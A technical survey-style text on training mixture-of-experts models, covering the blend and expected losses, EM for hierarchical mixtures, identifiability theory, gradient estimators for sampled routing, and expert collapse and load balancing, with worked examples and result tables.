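A mixture trained on each expert's separate error can still blend the experts' outputs when it is used. *Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes (Ramachandran, 2017), describes the blend loss and the expected loss as two ways to train the same model, which operates identically after either. If the gate weights and the experts' distributions are correct, the blended output is the mean of the possible answers given the input, and no other single answer has a smaller average squared error. This is a reason to blend the outputs of a model that has already learned the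 distribution, but not a reason to train the model by minimising the blend loss.

The spread identity supports the same practice even when the model is imperfect. The blend's squared error equals the average squared error of a randomly drawn expert minus the spread, so blending is never worse on average than drawing. In the running example with equal weights, the blend's error is 2.25, while a random draw's is 8.5 on average. The better expert alone would have an error of 1, but at test time the gate can only estimate which expert is better.

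Course notes from the University of Toronto explain the change of method with an analogy in which a government asks every citizen to estimate the size of a foreign army. While people are learning to estimate, the government does best not to tell them what the others said, or they will start to correct for one another's mistakes. When it needs a figure, it should average all the estimates.

The average is a poor choice when the possible answers are far apart. If the right answer is either 10 or 20, the blend of two accurate experts is 15, which minimises the squared error but is never correct. A user who needs a plausible answer would do better to take one expert's output.

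### Expectation-maximisation and hierarchies

In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1993) used expectation-maximisation (EM) instead of gradient descent to raise the mixture likelihood. The first step of EM uses the current experts and gate to compute each expert's responsibility for each case. The second step holds those responsibilities fixed. Each expert is refitted to the data, with every case weighted by that expert's responsibility for it, and the gate is trained to predict the responsibilities from the input.

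Suppose the desired output is 10 for inputs of kind A and 20 for inputs of kind B, and each of two experts can only output a constant. The experts start at 12 and 16, with equal gate weights and a standard deviation of 1. For kind A, the first expert is off by 2 and the second by 6, so the first has a responsibility of almost exactly 1. For kind B, the errors are 8 and 4, so the second has almost all the responsibility. In one round, refitting moves the first expert to 10 and the second to 20, and the gate learns to send A to the first and B to the second, which solves the task. If both experts had started at 15, their responsibilities would have been equal, and refitting would have left both at 15 after any number of rounds.

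Ramachandran's notes show why the refitting step suits separate experts. With the responsibilities fixed, the quantity to maximise is

Q = Σ over cases Σᵢ rᵢ[log Pᵢ(d) + log pᵢ].

The first logarithm contains only the parameters of expert i and the second only those of the gate, so each expert and the gate can be refit independently. The experts influence one another only when the next round recomputes the responsibilities. Any change that raises Q also raises the likelihood.

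Jordan and Jacobs had a practical reason to look for a new method. In a short paper with the same title, Jordan (1994) recalled that gradient training of mixtures had found reasonable solutions to particular problems but had not converged significantly faster than ordinary multilayer networks. Jordan and Xu (1993), in *Convergence Results for the EM Approach to Mixtures of Experts Architectures*, noted that EM converged significantly faster in Jordan and Jacobs's experiments.

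In *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM*, Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi (2024) proved that EM for a broad class of mixtures is equivalent to a form of mirror descent. This relative of gradient descent limits each step by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of by how far it moves the parameters. They also identified conditions under which the error shrinks by a constant factor per round once EM is near a solution. In their experiments, on synthetic data and small real data sets, EM was faster and more accurate than gradient descent. These results are weak evidence about large networks, whose experts cannot be refit exactly. Methods that improve the fit in the second step without fully optimising it are called generalised EM, and Jordan and Jacobs warned that they often converge much more slowly.

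The hierarchical mixtures of Jordan and Jacobs arrange several gates in a tree with the experts as its leaves. The top gate splits the weight among the branches, and a gate on each branch splits that branch's share further. If the top gate gives a branch 0.6 and the lower gate gives an expert half of that, the expert's weight is 0.3. Responsibilities also multiply along the path, and EM works as before. The experts can be very simple, such as straight-line fits, because the tree can divide the inputs into many small regions.

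Dividing the data makes each expert's parameters less reliable, because each expert learns from fewer cases. The full effect occurs in decision-tree methods such as CART, which place each case in only one region. A hierarchical mixture has soft boundaries, so cases near a boundary help to fit the experts on both sides. A soft boundary therefore isn't necessarily a sign that the experts have failed to separate. The size of the gate's parameters controls how soft the boundaries are. Large values make the switch from one expert to the next abrupt, small values make it gradual, and if all the values are zero, the tree is a fixed average of its experts.

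### How the experts divided the vowels

Both vowel experiments of 1991 used the likelihood as the training objective for their mixtures. Jacobs and colleagues used recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, 50 for training and 25 for testing, and described each sound by its two main resonant frequencies, or formants. The vowels formed two pairs, and the two vowels in each pair overlapped. Each expert could draw only one straight dividing line, so no single expert could tell all four vowels apart.

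Mixtures of four experts learned in 1,124 passes through the data, about half the 2,209 that single networks with six hidden units needed. The gap widened with more capacity, as mixtures of eight experts took 1,083 passes and networks with twelve hidden units took 2,435. Each figure is an average of 25 runs. All four systems were equally accurate, and Jacobs and colleagues attributed this to the data, in which small shifts of the dividing lines don't change which cases are misclassified. The mixtures clearly learned faster on this task, but Jordan's later remark about gradient training suggests that this advantage was not typical.

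At the start of the experiment, the gate gave the experts equal weights, so each received errors from all four vowels and all the dividing lines moved towards the same compromise position. Small differences then grew as an expert that received more error from one pair of vowels adapted to that pair, and the lines moved apart. In one run with eight experts, one specialised in the first pair. Two others shared the second pair, and their straight lines together approximated its slightly curved boundary. The remaining five had gate weights of almost zero. In every run, only two or three experts stayed active. This did no harm on such a small task, but it is a serious training failure in large models.

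Nowlan and Hinton extended the test to ten vowels from 32 men, 28 women and 15 children, and varied the information available to the gate. In the simplest version, gate and experts both received the formants. In the others, the gate instead received only facts about the speaker. The single networks received everything the mixture did. The error rates were:

| Information besides the formants | Mixture, training data | Single network, training data | Mixture, new speakers | Single network, new speakers |
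|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 21.8% | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Speaker's identity | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Man, woman or child | 13.0% | 15.4% | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Speaker's formant range | 11.6% | 13.5% | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| Category and range | 5.6% | 13.1% | 6.2% | 16.1% |

The mixture had the lower error in every comparison. The last row shows the largest relative gap, but it is also the least even comparison. Nowlan and Hinton trained that mixture in stages. Three experts first learned while the gate received only the category, and copies of them then specialised further once the gate also received the formant range. They tried several procedures for the single network but found none as effective. The ability to train in stages is an advantage of the mixture design, but the row doesn't measure the effect of the loss function.

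The test on new speakers also differed when the gate received the speaker's identity, because the gate cannot use an identity that was not in its training data. For each new speaker, Nowlan and Hinton used one recording of each of three vowels to find the expert that suited the speaker, then tested that expert on the speaker's other 17 recordings. The chosen experts misclassified 6.4% of these recordings. Nowlan and Hinton saw no straightforward way to adapt the single network as quickly.

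The gate's input affected how the mixture divided the task. When the gate received only formants, the experts specialised by tongue position. In every run a single expert handled all four front vowels, such as those in "heed" and "had", while several experts shared the back vowels in ways that varied between runs. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, the experts roughly divided the speakers into men, women and children, although the identity codes did not contain these categories. In the run described earlier, 43% of the women went to an expert of their own, 29% to the children's expert and 18% to the men's.

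A gate can only separate cases that differ in its input, so the groups partly reflect which input the designer chose. The two experiments show that the likelihood leads experts to take different cases, as the derivatives predict. Neither included a mixture trained with the blend loss for comparison, so they do not show how much of the division is due to the likelihood.

### What the data can reveal about each expert

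Even if training corrects each expert separately, the data may not determine each expert separately. Statisticians call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether two different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. *Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho, 2023) examines mixtures in which each expert is a straight line plus Gaussian noise and the gate is a softmax of straight-line scores. The data can determine the gate's parameters only up to a common shift, but this ambiguity is harmless because only the differences between gate scores matter.

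A second ambiguity connects the gate with the experts. For an input x, let expert i have the mean output ax + b and the gate score βx + c. The expert's unnormalised contribution to the density of an output is then u = exp(βx + c) f, where f is a Gaussian density centred on ax + b. The derivatives of u satisfy

∂²u/∂β∂b = ∂u/∂a.

Changing the slope of the gate's score and the expert's intercept together can have much the same effect as changing the expert's slope. Suppose the true model has one expert, and a designer fits two with the same slope as the true one, one with an intercept slightly too high and the other slightly too low. If the gate gradually shifts weight to the higher one as x grows, the average output rises a little faster than either line, as if a single expert had a steeper slope. Errors in the gate's parameters and the experts' parameters can therefore nearly cancel in the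 predictions.

The ambiguity does little damage when the designer chooses the right number of experts. The errors of all the parameters then shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases, so four times as much data halves them. With too many experts, several fitted experts can cover one true expert, and the guaranteed rates of Nguyen and colleagues become much slower. Apart from logarithmic factors, they imply these increases in data to halve the error:

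| Fitted experts per true expert | Expert's slope and variance | Expert's intercept and gate's slope |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 times | 4 times |
| Two | 16 times | 256 times |
| Three | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The predicted distribution as a whole still improves at the fast rate in every row, so a mixture can predict well long before anyone can say with confidence what each expert computes.

Merging experts can fix much of this. In *Dendrograms of Mixing Measures for Softmax-Gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts*, Do, Mai and colleagues (2026) fit one mixture with too many experts and then merged the most similar ones step by step. They proved that the merged parameters reach nearly the fast rate, and that the sequence of merges identifies the true number of experts given enough data. The method selected two experts when applied to measurements of drought response in maize.

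In classification, Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues (2024) found another form of the interaction in *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts*. It appears when some true expert gives the same class probabilities for every input. A change in that expert's dependence on the input is then hard to distinguish in the data from a change in the gate. With too many experts, the errors can shrink more slowly than any power of n, perhaps only like 1/log n. Feeding the gate a suitable nonlinear transformation of the input removes the interaction and restores the faster rates.

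These theorems assume that the data come from a mixture with simple experts and a softmax gate over all of them. They do not cover experts that are deep networks, where many more parameter settings can produce the same function.

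## Sampling experts inside a deep network

The 1991 losses compare each expert's output with a desired output. In a deep network, most experts sit in hidden layers. Each produces a list of numbers for the next layer to process, and the training data doesn't specify what those numbers should be.

A designer could still judge a hidden expert by its effect on the final answer. Suppose one expert in each layer supplies that layer's whole output. Each choice of experts across the layers is then a path through the network, with its own final output and loss. The expected loss from the previous section is the average of these losses, weighted by the probability that the gates choose each path. With a single mixture layer of four experts, computing it takes four runs of the network per training case. With four experts in each of 12 layers, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 paths. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber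 (2018), in *Modular Networks*, give the general count as M^(KL), for K choices among M modules in each of L layers. The mixture likelihood also requires a sum over that many terms.

This leaves two computationally feasible options. The network can blend the experts' outputs at every layer, which takes one run but again averages the outputs before computing the error. Or it can sample one path and run only the experts on that path.

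### Blending at every layer

If a hidden layer outputs the blend z = Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ, the chain rule gives each expert the correction

∂E/∂oᵢ = pᵢ ∂E/∂z.

The factor ∂E/∂z is the same for every expert in the layer, so the experts are coupled inside the network, as they are under the blend loss. But every step is smooth, so backpropagation can train the gates and the experts together.

In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever built a network with two mixture layers of four experts each, which gives 16 possible pairs of experts. Their main task was to classify handwritten digits shifted at random by up to four pixels in each direction. After training, the gate weights in the first layer depended on the digit's position and hardly at all on its class, while those in the second layer depended on its class and not its position.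 Digits that are easy to confuse, such as 3 and 5, tended to go to the same expert.

So the gates can divide the cases in a neat and interpretable way even when the experts are blended. The division did need some help, because with plain gradient descent the experts that did best on the first few examples took over (the next section deals with this problem). Eigen and colleagues therefore temporarily cut off any expert whose accumulated gate weight exceeded the average by too much. That rule favours even use but doesn't refer to positions or digits, so the particular division must have come from the task. The gate weights show only how much each expert contributed to a blend, not what it would do alone.

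The division did little to improve accuracy. The largest model misclassified 1.42% of the test digits, compared with 1.33% for a version with only one expert in the second layer and 1.30% for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. The full mixture beat the single-expert version at two of the four model sizes and did worse at the other two. On a second task, recognising 40 speech sounds from short recordings, both versions had a test error of about 55%, although the mixture fitted the training data better.

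### Why a random draw stops backpropagation

Sampling takes less computation than blending because the network runs only the experts on the chosen path. Backpropagation can train those experts as if they formed an ordinary network. When one expert supplies its layer's whole output, its correction does not depend on what the layer's other experts would have produced, although it depends on the experts sampled in other layers.

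Sampling an expert leaves backpropagation with no useful gradient to pass to the gate. To choose between two experts, a computer can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and take the first expert if u is below p₁. If p₁ is 0.5 and u is 0.3, the same expert runs when p₁ rises to 0.501, and the loss stays the same. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gate's score is therefore zero. At the exact threshold, where p₁ equals u, the loss jumps and the derivative does not exist.

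But the average loss over many draws changes smoothly with p₁. Training the gate requires the slope of that average, which the methods below estimate from single draws.

### The score-function estimator

Let ℓᵢ be the final loss when the gate draws expert i. The expected loss is J = Σᵢ pᵢℓᵢ. For any probability, ∂pᵢ/∂xₖ = pᵢ ∂log pᵢ/∂xₖ, and substituting this gives

∂J/∂xₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ (ℓᵢ ∂log pᵢ/∂xₖ).

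The right side is an average over draws of the quantity in brackets, so one draw gives an unbiased estimate of the slope, meaning one that is correct on average. With a softmax gate, ∂log pᵢ/∂xₖ equals 1 − pₖ if the gate drew expert k and −pₖ if it drew another one. The method needs only the loss of the path that ran. It is called the score-function estimator because statisticians call the derivative of a log probability the score, which is unrelated to the gate's scores. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its choices, the method is called REINFORCE.

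In the earlier example, the losses are 1 and 16 and the gate weights are equal. The true derivative for the first expert's score is −3.75, so gradient descent should raise that score. If the gate draws the first expert, the estimate is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it draws the second, the estimate is 16 × (−0.5) = −8. These average to the true derivative, −3.75, but neither is close to it, and 0.5 has the wrong sign. Drawing the better expert lowers that expert's probability, because every loss is positive and the estimator lowers the probability of the chosen expert whenever the loss is positive.

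Subtracting a baseline b from the loss changes the estimate to (ℓᵢ − b) ∂log pᵢ/∂xₖ and can make it vary less between draws. The average estimate stays the same because the gate's probabilities always sum to one, which makes the average of ∂log pᵢ/∂xₖ zero. With b = 8.5, the average of the two losses, both draws give the exact gradient: (1 − 8.5) × 0.5 = −3.75 and (16 − 8.5) × (−0.5) = −3.75.

In practice a baseline works less well, for several reasons:

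- Finding the value 8.5 took both losses, and a network that samples knows only one. It has to predict the baseline. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, trained a small extra network for this.
- The average loss is the ideal baseline only at equal weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 2.5 and the estimates are −0.15 and −12.15, while the true derivative is −1.35. Here a baseline of 14.5 would remove the noise.
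- With three or more experts whose losses all differ, no single baseline removes the noise.
- In a network with 12 mixture layers, one final loss has to serve for all 12 draws. For the gate in any one layer, the luck of the other 11 draws is more noise.

### Straight-through gradients

The straight-through estimator trades this noise for bias. It uses the hard choice when the network computes its output and a soft blend when it computes the gate's derivatives:

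1. The gate computes its weights and draws one expert, and the layer outputs that expert's output alone.
2. Backpropagation finds g, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, at the output that the layer really produced.
3. For the gate only, the method then calculates as if the layer had output the blend y = Σⱼ pⱼoⱼ. The estimate for score xₖ is pₖ g·(oₖ − y).

Suppose the layer is the last one, the experts' outputs are the usual 9 and 14, and the target is 10. At equal weights, drawing the first expert gives g = −2 and an estimate of 0.5 × (−2) × (9 − 11.5) = 2.5. Drawing the second gives g = 8 and an estimate of −10. The average is −3.75, which is correct.

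If the weights are instead 0.9 and 0.1, the estimates are 0.9 and −3.6, a much narrower range than the 0.1 and −14.4 of the score-function estimator without a baseline. But their probability-weighted average is 0.45, while the true derivative is −1.35, so training would on average lower the score of the better expert.

With a squared error, g is proportional to the difference between the output and the target, so its average over draws equals its value at the blend. The error arises because the straight-through estimate therefore averages to the gate's derivative under the blend loss. The gate again gives more weight to experts whose errors cancel, although the network never adds their outputs. The estimate was correct at equal weights only because the spread between the outputs is greatest there, so its slope is zero. With other losses, the match to the blend loss is approximate.

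This shows that a network can sample a single expert for every input and still train its gate largely as if it were blending experts, so sampling alone does not determine which loss trains the gate.

Step 3 also needs the outputs of all the experts, so sampling saves no computation during training. Muqeeth and colleagues used a version that needs less computation because it includes only the chosen expert's output. In the example with equal weights, this version gives estimates of −4.5 and −28, which average −16.25 instead of −3.75. Worse, adding the same constant to both outputs and to the target would change these estimates, even though no expert's error had changed.

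### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Another way to let derivatives through is to move the randomness out of the choice. For each expert, the computer draws a noise value nᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Such values follow the Gumbel distribution. If it adds nᵢ to log pᵢ and picks the expert with the highest total, it picks each expert with exactly the gate's probability. So far this is only a roundabout way to draw an expert. The relaxation replaces the pick with a softmax,

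wᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + nᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + nⱼ)/τ),

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. Once the noise is fixed, the weights wᵢ are a smooth function of the gate's scores, and backpropagation works.

If two experts have equal probabilities and the first draws noise that is 0.7 higher, its weight is 0.999 at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to a hard choice. At a temperature of 1 its weight is 0.67, and at 10 it is 0.52, nearly an even blend. A low temperature brings the method close to true sampling, but the gradients are noisy because the weights change sharply when the scores are nearly tied and hardly at all otherwise. A high temperature makes the gradients less noisy, but they are then based on the error of a blend instead of the error of a single sampled expert. Designers usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

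The plain relaxation runs every expert, while a variant called straight-through Gumbel-softmax runs only the expert with the highest total and uses the soft weights to compute the gate's derivatives.

*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) measured the trade-off between noise and bias by comparing thousands of gradient estimates with the true gradient, using random choice problems small enough to calculate it. At a temperature of 0.5, the Gumbel-softmax estimates varied much less than those of REINFORCE but had a larger mean squared error, which counts both noise and bias. RELAX, an estimator that uses a trained helper network to reduce the noise, varied very little when there were many choices, but its error was even larger. Rosenbaum and colleagues suspected that the helper had received too little training in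 this test.

### Expectation-maximisation over sampled paths

Kirsch and colleagues avoided differentiating through the draw. Their method gives the gates a target by storing, for every training case, the best path found so far. Training alternates between two steps:

1. For a small batch of cases, the gates draw several new paths. Each path a receives a value, the probability it gives the correct output multiplied by the probability that the gates choose it. The best of the new paths replaces the stored one if its value is higher.
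2. With the stored paths held fixed, gradient descent takes many steps. The experts on a case's stored path learn to produce the correct output, and the gates learn to predict that path from the input.

If the stored path gives the correct word a probability of 0.2 and the gates choose that path with probability 0.1, its value is the product, 0.02. A new path with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 has a value of 0.025, so it replaces the stored path. Training the gates is then an ordinary classification problem with the stored path as the label, and it needs no gradient estimator.

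This is a rough version of the expectation-maximisation that Jordan and Jacobs used. Their method spreads each case over all the experts in proportion to their responsibilities, whereas Kirsch and colleagues assign all the responsibility to one path, which they find by sampling. They also show that REINFORCE, an alternative method, raises the log probability of the correct output averaged over all paths. This average is the deep network's counterpart of the expected loss, and it can never exceed the logarithm of the mixture likelihood.

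For a language test, Kirsch and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read text word by word, on 0.9 million words of the Penn Treebank. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. The last column gives results for a network that used the same modules for every word, with as many active as in the other networks in its row.

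| Modules available | Modules used per word | EM | REINFORCE | Fixed modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 236.8 | 240.5 | 247.4 |
| 15 | 1 | 229.7 | 240.8 | 247.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 236.3 | 267.6 | 241.3 |
| 15 | 3 | 246.5 | 274.1 | 241.3 |

EM did better than REINFORCE in every row, and the gap was widest when the gates picked three modules, which gave far more combinations to try. Networks trained with a noisy form of top-k gating did much worse, with perplexities of 338 and 423. But with three of 15 modules in use, even EM did worse than a network that didn't select modules. All these runs lasted only 50,000 steps, and the models were tiny by current standards.

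On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the modular network fitted the training images better than an ordinary network but did no better on new images. Kirsch and colleagues found that the gates had overfitted to specific features. More accurate gradients would not have fixed this, but a gate with a more restricted structure reduced the overfitting considerably.

### Noisy gradients or modularity

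A sampled mixture may perform badly because its gate is poorly trained or because dividing the network into experts itself hurts performance. An experiment can separate these causes by including networks whose gate needs no gradient estimator.

Muqeeth and colleagues ran such a comparison to test their own method, SMEAR, which averages the experts' parameters instead of their outputs. The layer runs a single merged expert with parameters Σᵢ pᵢθᵢ, where θᵢ stands for the parameters of expert i. Every step is smooth, so the gate gets exact gradients. The averaging takes little computation if it happens once per text rather than once per token. For eight experts and a text of 128 tokens, it adds about 3% to the computation needed to run one expert, while blending the outputs of all eight would take eight times as much computation as running one.

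SMEAR couples the experts thoroughly by the standard of the blend loss. No expert processes an input alone. The correction to expert i is pᵢ times the correction to the merged expert, so on any one input all the experts move in the same direction. They can diverge only because the gate weights differ from input to input.

The comparison covered eight of the nine language datasets in the GLUE collection, and DomainNet, which contains pictures of the same 345 kinds of object in six styles. In both cases Muqeeth and colleagues took a trained network, froze almost all of it and inserted small experts, one for each dataset or style. The scores are averages of five runs:

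| Method | GLUE | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random expert for each example | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| One expert, equal computation | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| One large expert, equal parameters | 80.2 | 60.8 |
| Expert assigned by dataset or style | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Sampled, straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 77.9 | 58.5 |
| Sampled, REINFORCE | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| SMEAR | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| Blend of all outputs | 81.7 | 62.9 |

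The DomainNet results fit the view that the problem lies in training the gate. Assigning experts by style, which needs no learned gate, beat a single large expert with as many parameters, so the division itself did no harm. Both sampled methods scored below that large expert. Blending and SMEAR, which have exact gradients, scored highest even though they couple the experts. However, sampling also trains only one expert per layer on each example, while blending and SMEAR train all of them, so gradient noise may not explain the whole difference.

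The results on GLUE are less clear. Assigning experts by dataset scored lower than using one large expert, presumably because experts could no longer learn from related datasets. SMEAR's lead over REINFORCE also comes from a single dataset, CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. SMEAR scored 33.8 on it and REINFORCE 14.1, but the scores varied widely between runs. Averaged over the other ten measures, REINFORCE was slightly ahead, at 86.6 against 86.4. SMEAR was also trained with expert dropout, which randomly switches experts off, while REINFORCE was not because dropout made it perform worse. In single runs without dropout, SMEAR scored 80.2 and REINFORCE 79.8.

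Results from much larger models also suggest that sampling can be useful despite noisy gradients. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and up to 200 billion parameters in total. They compared three gates: one trained by REINFORCE with a learned baseline, one that picked the highest-scoring expert subject to a balancing step, and a fixed rule that assigned experts by the identity of the token. At every size tested, all three outperformed dense models that used the same amount of computation. The balanced gate did best, followed by REINFORCE and then the fixed rule.

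The fixed rule uses no gate gradients and still beat dense models, which shows that separate experts can help even when routing isn't learned. The REINFORCE gate did better than the fixed rule, so its noisy gradients carried useful information, but it fell behind the balanced gate as models grew. Clark and colleagues extrapolated to the model size at which adding experts would stop helping. They got 937 billion parameters per input for the balanced gate, 85 billion for REINFORCE and 83 billion for the fixed rule. These figures hold only for training on 130 billion tokens, far fewer than current models receive. The balanced and REINFORCE gates also differed in more than their gradients, so noise may not explain the whole gap between them.

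Rosenbaum and colleagues trained routing networks, in which a gate picks one module after another, on image classification and on a language task about what a sentence implies. Gates trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice and mostly takes the highest, consistently beat gates trained by REINFORCE, Gumbel-softmax or RELAX, and the lead grew with the number of routed layers. They suspected that the other methods tried inferior modules too often, and that each trial disrupted a module by training it on an example that did not suit it. When they made REINFORCE take the best-rated module more often, it behaved more like Q-learning. So part of the problem is that exploration disrupts the experts, which a less noisy estimate for the gate would not fix.

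The other cause is overfitting. In one language experiment, a routed network and an ordinary one both fitted more than 99.5% of the training cases, but the routed network's test accuracy was about 10% lower. Rosenbaum and colleagues attribute such failures to flexibility, because a network with many paths can give small groups of training cases their own path and fit their noise. They did little tuning and describe most of their results as qualitative.

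### Recent tests on language models

Work on gate gradients has since moved to networks that run several experts per token and blend their outputs. Conventional training passes derivatives only through the gate weights of the selected experts and ignores that a change in the scores could alter the selection. DenseMixer, a fine-tuning method, runs all the experts during training and applies a straight-through estimate to the selection. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) calls this the more precise approximation. It gives the gate information about unselected experts, but the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 shows that such an estimate can still point in the wrong direction.

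*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) returned to sampling. Its gate draws a set of exactly k experts, giving more probability to sets whose members have high scores. A layer that uses eight of its 64 experts at a time has about 4.4 billion possible sets. But the probability of a set is a product of one factor per expert, so an algorithm can calculate each expert's exact chance of being in the set in a number of steps proportional to 64 × 8. The loss doesn't split into factors, so this shortcut doesn't work for it. ProbMoE therefore uses a straight-through estimate, in which the network runs the sampled set but the gate's derivatives flow through the exact chances of selection. After training, the network uses the most probable set.

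Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, on several tasks. The scores for the other methods come from the DenseMixer project and not from new runs. For mathematics and translation they are:

| Gate during fine-tuning | OLMoE, mathematics | OLMoE, translation | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 44.9 | 28.3 | 53.4 | 32.8 |
| Conventional | 45.9 | 27.6 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
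| DenseMixer | 47.0 | 30.3 | 55.0 | 33.8 |
| ProbMoE | 50.2 | 31.6 | 53.3 | 39.2 |

A further test on OLMoE separated the effect of sampling experts from the effect of the gradient. With sampling and ProbMoE's gradient, the model solved 50.2% of the mathematics problems on average over three runs. With sampling and DenseMixer's gradient, it solved 46.6%, slightly less than with DenseMixer itself, which selects experts without sampling. ProbMoE's gradient without sampling also did worse than full ProbMoE. Sampling therefore helped only when the gradient matched the way the gate drew experts.

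Zhao and colleagues describe ProbMoE as sparse in both training and use. That seems to conflict with their gradient formula, which includes the output of every expert, selected or not.

REINFORCE is also still used, and it suits tasks where the training signal is already a reward. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train a gate that picks one expert at each step of an agent's task.

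When a gate already works, training it with a poor gradient can be worse than leaving it frozen. On Qwen, freezing the gate beat conventional gate training on four of the five fine-tuning tasks. After fine-tuning with SparseMixer, another gradient method, the model solved 1.3% of the mathematics problems, down from 38.7% before fine-tuning. All these models had pretrained gates, though, and Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining with ProbMoE to future work, so the comparison can't show which estimator would best train a gate from scratch.

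## Unused experts and load balancing

Even with exact gradients, a mixture can end up using only a few of its experts. The gate learns which expert is best for each input while the experts are still changing, and how they change depends on the inputs the gate sends them.

Rosenbaum and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. At the start of training the experts' parameters are random, so the gate chooses among experts that cannot yet do anything useful. If its choices keep changing, no expert gets the same kind of case for long enough to learn it. Some of the networks they trained never got past this phase and did no better than random guessing. Lowering the gate's learning rate often helped, and starting with easier examples can also help, but neither works in every setting.

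This instability is one of five challenges they list for networks that learn both the experts and how to choose between them. The others are collapse, overfitting, choosing between experts of different designs, and the lack of a mathematical framework. Different designs are hard to compare because an expert that learns slowly may do best in the end, and finding out requires training it on cases that may disrupt it. The framework is missing because the standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed set of actions, while here each action selects an expert that keeps changing.

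### How a few experts take over

Collapse, the state in which the gate uses only a few of the available experts, usually develops through a feedback loop:

1. Random starting values make one expert slightly better than the others on many inputs.
2. The gate gives that expert more weight or selects it more often.
3. The expert learns from more cases, and the other experts learn from fewer.
4. Its lead grows, so the gate favours it even more.

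Suppose the desired output is 10 for one kind of input and 20 for another, and the two kinds are equally common. Each of two experts can output only a constant, and the gate sends each input to the expert with the smaller error. Experts at 10 and 20 would make no errors, but these start at 13 and 2. The first expert is closer to both targets, so it gets every input and settles at 15, where it is always wrong by 5. The second expert would be wrong by 8 or 18, so it never gets an input and stays at 2.

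The gate in this example always picked the expert that was better at the time. To start using the second expert, it would have to send that expert the inputs with target 10 while it was still worse at them. Once the second expert's output rose above 5, it would be the better choice for those inputs, and the first expert could move to 20. With the starting values of 12 and 16 from the earlier example, the experts divide the same task immediately, so the outcome depends on where they start.

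A softmax gate never reduces a weight to exactly zero, so a neglected expert keeps learning a little and can in principle return. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analysed how long this takes. Suppose one of two experts has the small weight p, and the loss would fall at a constant rate A as weight moved to it. With exact gradients and very small steps, the weight grows at the rate

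dp/dt = 2A p²(1 − p)².

The derivatives for the gate's scores are proportional to p(1 − p), and so is the change in the weights when the scores change. If A is 1, an expert needs about 7 units of time to reach a weight of 0.5 from 0.1, 54 from 0.01, and 506 from 0.001. The gradient points in the right direction the whole time, but recovery takes roughly ten times as long when the starting weight is ten times smaller.

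Xu and colleagues also examined mixtures whose experts learn along with the gate. For a single target and squared error on the blended output, they proved that every weight settles above zero. But if the experts learn slowly, the weights behave for a long time almost as if the experts were fixed, and a weight can stay close to zero during that time. These proofs cover a simple model in which each expert's output can change freely.

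### Redundant experts and overfitting

Two measures from Kirsch and colleagues help to separate collapse from a gate that makes clear choices. Both use entropy, which is zero if one expert has all the weight and largest if all experts have equal weight. The first measure is the average entropy of the gate weights for single inputs. The second averages the gate weights over a batch, the group of cases behind one training step, and then takes the entropy of that average. With four experts they give:

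| What the gate does | Entropy per input | Entropy over the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one expert per input, all four equally often | 0 | 1.39 |
| Picks the same expert for every input | 0 | 0 |
| Gives all four equal weight on every input | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The networks of Kirsch and colleagues reached the ideal result in a small test with two kinds of input and two modules. The entropy per input fell to zero, and the entropy over the batch settled near 0.69, the maximum for two modules. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) turns the same two quantities into training losses, one favouring a sharp choice for each token and the other favouring even use of the experts over the batch.

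Neither measure shows whether the experts differ from one another. Four identical copies of one expert could share the inputs evenly and match the first row of the table. Do, Le and Tran treat this redundancy as a separate problem in *SimSMoE*. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) use "collapse" with another meaning in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, where the tokens' internal representations cluster around one central point per expert.

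Agarap and Azcarraga (2026), in *Mixture of Experts with Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, attribute redundancy to the input. If images of different classes look alike to the gate, it sends overlapping groups of images to several experts, which then learn much the same thing. Their remedy is an extra loss that draws images of the same class together before they reach the gate and the experts. They trained the mixtures on the expected loss, with cross-entropy as each expert's error, and used only the top expert at test time. The accuracies, averaged over repeated runs, were:

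| Image collection | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.36% | 99.25% | Yes |
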